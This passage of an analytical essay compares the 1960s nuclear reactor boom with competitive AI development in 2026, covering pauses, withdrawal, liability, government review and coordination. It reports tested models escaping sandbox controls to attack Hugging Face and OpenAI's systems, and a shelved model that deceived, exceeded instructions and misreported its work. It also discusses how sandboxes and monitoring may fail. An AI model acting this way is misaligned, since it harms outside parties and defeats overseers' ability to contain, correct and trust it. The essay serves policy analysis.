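Four vendors shared the orders of 1966, however, and a vendor that lost one bid could try again, so each had less reason to risk everything on one sale than if they had been competing for a single prize. The vendors also knew little about their own ability to build large plants cheaply. In the model, teams that know nothing about their own capability are the most careful, but General Electric was confident, and the model does not cover companies that misjudge themselves.

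The model also leaves out a regulator, which the reactor vendors had. A reader suggests adding one in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper. Another objection there is that a team may need some safety for its AI to work at all. Reactor vendors had a similar incentive because utilities wanted plants that ran reliably, but this gave them little reason to prepare for accidents that might never happen.

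In the model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, including the one that causes it. A reactor accident could hurt the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did through the rules that followed, but it would not have put every vendor out of business. The Price-Anderson Act also limited what a vendor could owe the public. A vendor therefore had less to lose from an accident than the teams in the model, and more reason to take risks.

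The assumption that there is only one prize may fit AI developers better than it fit the reactor vendors. If self-improving AI worked as Anthropic assumed in its plan, a small lead could grow quickly, and the company in second place might not get another chance.

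## The case that AI differs from the reactor boom

The best reason to doubt that AI will repeat the reactor boom is that a model is far quicker to build, change and withdraw than a power station. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks because of safety concerns. That speed let it stop and restart within a month. In the 1960s, by contrast, General Electric and Westinghouse kept selling large reactors while the main test of emergency cooling was still years away.

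### How soon experience arrives

Reactors whose owners applied for a permit in 1966 took an average of 86 months to reach commercial operation. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that the model came nearly two months after the general release of its predecessor, GPT-5.6. At one model every two months, a developer would release 43 models in the time it took to license and build one reactor, and could apply what it learned from each model to the next.

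Developers also learn from models they have not released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. Employees who tried it saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. Nuclear regulators waited more than a decade for comparable results from the LOFT test reactor.

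Fast feedback works best for failures that happen often. If a model completes *n* tasks without a serious failure, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. A million clean tasks would therefore rule out rates above about 3 in a million, but a model that then performed a billion tasks could still fail 3,000 times. The rule also assumes that someone would notice a failure and that future tasks resemble past ones. A new model with new abilities weakens the second assumption, so a developer who releases models frequently learns more overall but has less experience with each one. Reactor owners, by contrast, learned slowly but ran the same machines for decades and eventually corrected many of the machines' faults.

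### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are a good test of whether a developer will use its freedom to stop.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and slows its development |
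| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, at first to selected organisations |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It was the first time the company had halted any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2026), and company policy had committed it to pausing at that level of risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to research. New monitoring alone uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it checks.

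OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model could also give inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

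No reactor vendor in the 1960s cancelled a large plant because of a safety test. But cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI much less than abandoning a half-built reactor would have cost a utility. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models, Sol and Luna, the same month, so it had new products to sell. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for an improved model. That delay was long enough if OpenAI removed the deception, but not if it only made the deception harder to detect.

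### What a company can take back

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every customer at once. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has permanently switched off one of the unreleased models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July, less than three weeks later. By contrast, when Stephen Hanauer suggested discouraging small reactor containments in 1972, a colleague replied that the industry already relied on them too heavily to do that. An AI model could become similarly hard to withdraw if hospitals, banks or armies came to depend on it and could not quickly replace it.

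Developers cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone may have copied them. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes OpenAI's chief executive making this point in 2025, when he postponed a downloadable model. Published weights are in one way harder to control than a reactor, because regulators know where every reactor is and can order its owner to shut it down.

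Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's internal tests, so cancelling a public release would not have prevented it. In July 2026, lawmakers in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

### Who loses the money

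Utilities could often pass reactor cost overruns on to customers who had no other supplier, but most AI customers can leave with little notice. If an AI developer spends too much, its shareholders and lenders lose money first, and they can refuse to put in more.

This makes AI developers more like General Electric in the turnkey years than like the utilities that ordered reactors afterwards. General Electric's shareholders bore the turnkey losses, but the company still sold seven plants before it had finished one. Investors can limit spending only once they see it is excessive, and AI companies are signing leases of up to 30 years. A developer may learn how a model behaves within weeks but may take years to find out whether anyone needs the data centre.

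Some of the losses could still reach the public. A regulated utility that builds a power station for a data centre may ask to add the station to its rate base. If the data centre then closes and its contract does not cover the cost, regulators will have to decide whether other customers should pay, as they had to with cancelled reactors. If AI companies sell shares on public markets, pension funds and small investors would also bear some of the losses.

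The Price-Anderson Act capped what the nuclear industry owed the public for an accident, but even without a cap a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but its owners' expected loss is at most $1 billion. Investors acting only in their own interest would count at most a tenth of the expected damage, so losing first gives them a better reason to avoid wasteful spending than to avoid a catastrophe.

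### Control without a licence

Reactor owners needed a federal licence from the start of the commercial industry. AI developers in the United States did not, but the government now controls some of their releases in practice.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) calls "chaotic". The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI had not planned this restriction, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

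Critics with different politics call the result de facto licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation does so in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the liberal Center for American Progress does so in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, as does an October analysis in *Lawfare*. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it.

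The government therefore has some of the AEC's power but not its procedures, which required the AEC to publish the ACRS's advice on each reactor and hold public hearings. An AI company may not know what standard its model must meet. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based" in comments reported by PYMNTS. The system may also be legally weak. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit without a statutory basis, although export controls do have one.

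A formal licence would not be enough by itself, as the AEC's approvals of the 1960s showed. But in June the US government stopped an AI release within days, which answers the worry that no government could stop one in time.

### Slowing down while rivals continue

OpenAI slowed down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models the week GPT-6 Astra came out. An analyst wrote in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases.

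A company that accepts such a disadvantage is behaving better than would be expected in a simple race. But the disadvantage was brief, since OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model. Anthropic, by contrast, had withdrawn a commitment in February 2026 to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others without strong safeguards went ahead.

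Developers could avoid this problem by slowing down together. In September, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

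The suit shows the legal risk, though it doesn't prove that such an agreement exists. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint delay could look like such an agreement even if its purpose is safety. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

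A law that set the same safety standard for every AI developer would remove the need for a private agreement, as the ACRS's requests for better emergency cooling did for the reactor vendors in 1966. OpenAI now says it wants such a law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for the company that leading developers "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory national requirements, including shared criteria for when development should slow or stop.

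### Where AI is the harder problem

Reactor engineers in the 1960s had an agreed worst case to design against, the complete break of the largest cooling pipe. It was a poor guide to what happened at Three Mile Island, but engineers could calculate its effects and eventually test them. AI developers have no single agreed worst case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of severe risk, and the company acknowledges that its two main safety policies may define a catastrophe differently.

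Some AI developers hope to adopt the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that earlier papers on AI safety cases justified the method by its record in industries such as nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI treats a full safety case as a distant goal, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

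AI also lacks anything as dependable as a reactor's containment structure. The nearest equivalent is a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how this barrier failed in the Hugging Face case. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

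Engineers can estimate the heat, pressure and flying metal that a reactor's concrete shell has to withstand, but a sandbox is software, and developers are improving models' ability to find flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The sandbox may therefore become weaker as the model inside it improves, unless defenders use equally good models to strengthen it. OpenAI's monitoring is a second line of defence, but a response could take an hour, and a model could do a great deal of damage in that time. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and employees then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to stop the activity.

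AI also has more competitors, and they don't all answer to the same government. Four American vendors sold nearly all the boom's light-water reactors, and the AEC could impose a requirement on all four. No US agency can do that to a Chinese AI developer. RANE (2026) warns that American controls on AI releases could slow domestic companies and give their Chinese rivals an advantage abroad. The AEC also worried about a race with the Soviet Union, but Soviet reactors could not take General Electric's customers in New Jersey. A Chinese model can compete with an American one wherever people are allowed to download it.

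### Overregulation as the lesson of nuclear power

Some people draw the opposite lesson from nuclear history, that excessive caution ruined a useful technology and could do the same to AI. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, made this argument in a 2023 manifesto. He called the failure to build nuclear plants widely perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime, blamed it on the principle that innovators should prove a technology safe before using it, and opposed slowing AI. The Breakthrough Institute and Pielke provide much of the evidence for the nuclear part of the argument, since both attribute the rising cost of American reactors largely to regulation.

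If they are right, a rule can also do harm by preventing benefits that people would otherwise have received. A country that builds fewer reactors burns more coal, and a country that slows AI may wait longer for new medicines. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who suffered them.

Delays matter more for AI than they did for reactors. Construction permits applied for in 1966 took an average of 10.5 months, about an eighth of the time from application to operation. A 30-day government review of an AI model takes up half of a two-month gap between models. An AI company could lose its lead through a delay that a utility would hardly have noticed, although the comparison somewhat exaggerates the burden because a developer can work on its next model during the review.

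The main reply is that nuclear rules were so expensive partly because they came late and forced builders to tear out finished work. Earlier tests and more complete designs would have avoided some of that cost. Retraining a model or putting new safeguards around it is also cheaper than replacing pipes and concrete, so a late rule change should do less damage to AI than it did to nuclear power.

Weak oversight can also lead to stricter rules later. The AEC lost public trust by withholding bad test results, and courts and Congress then imposed changes on it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) credits nuclear governance with preventing the "strategic overlooking" of risks and argues that secrecy about AI development leaves everyone worse off, including developers. Lehane likewise says that widespread use of AI depends on strong safeguards.

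Critics of regulation have a better case against how the US government now controls model releases. AI developers must meet requirements they cannot read, which is a different problem from the changing requirements that hurt nuclear builders. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who can hold up a company's revenue can also demand unrelated concessions from it. Published standards would reduce that danger and still let the government stop an unsafe model.

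### Observations that would decide between the two cases

A better test than GPT-6.1 Astra would be whether a company clearly behind its rivals delays the model that would let it catch up in order to fix a serious safety problem. If several companies did this, the comparison with the reactor boom would look much weaker. It would look stronger if a company used its right to relax its safeguards because a rival had done so. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change, so outsiders should be able to see it.

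Knowing what outside reviewers see, and when, would be just as informative. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. METR's review of Anthropic showed that a developer will sometimes allow criticism to be published. A harder case would be a reviewer finding a serious problem shortly before a planned release. The ACRS was in a similar position in 1966, and it held back its letter on core melting.

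Incident reports would show how much developers withhold. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold said at an event that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for compulsory reporting and powers to investigate. If investigators with those powers found few serious incidents that companies had not already disclosed, there would be more reason to trust the companies' restraint.
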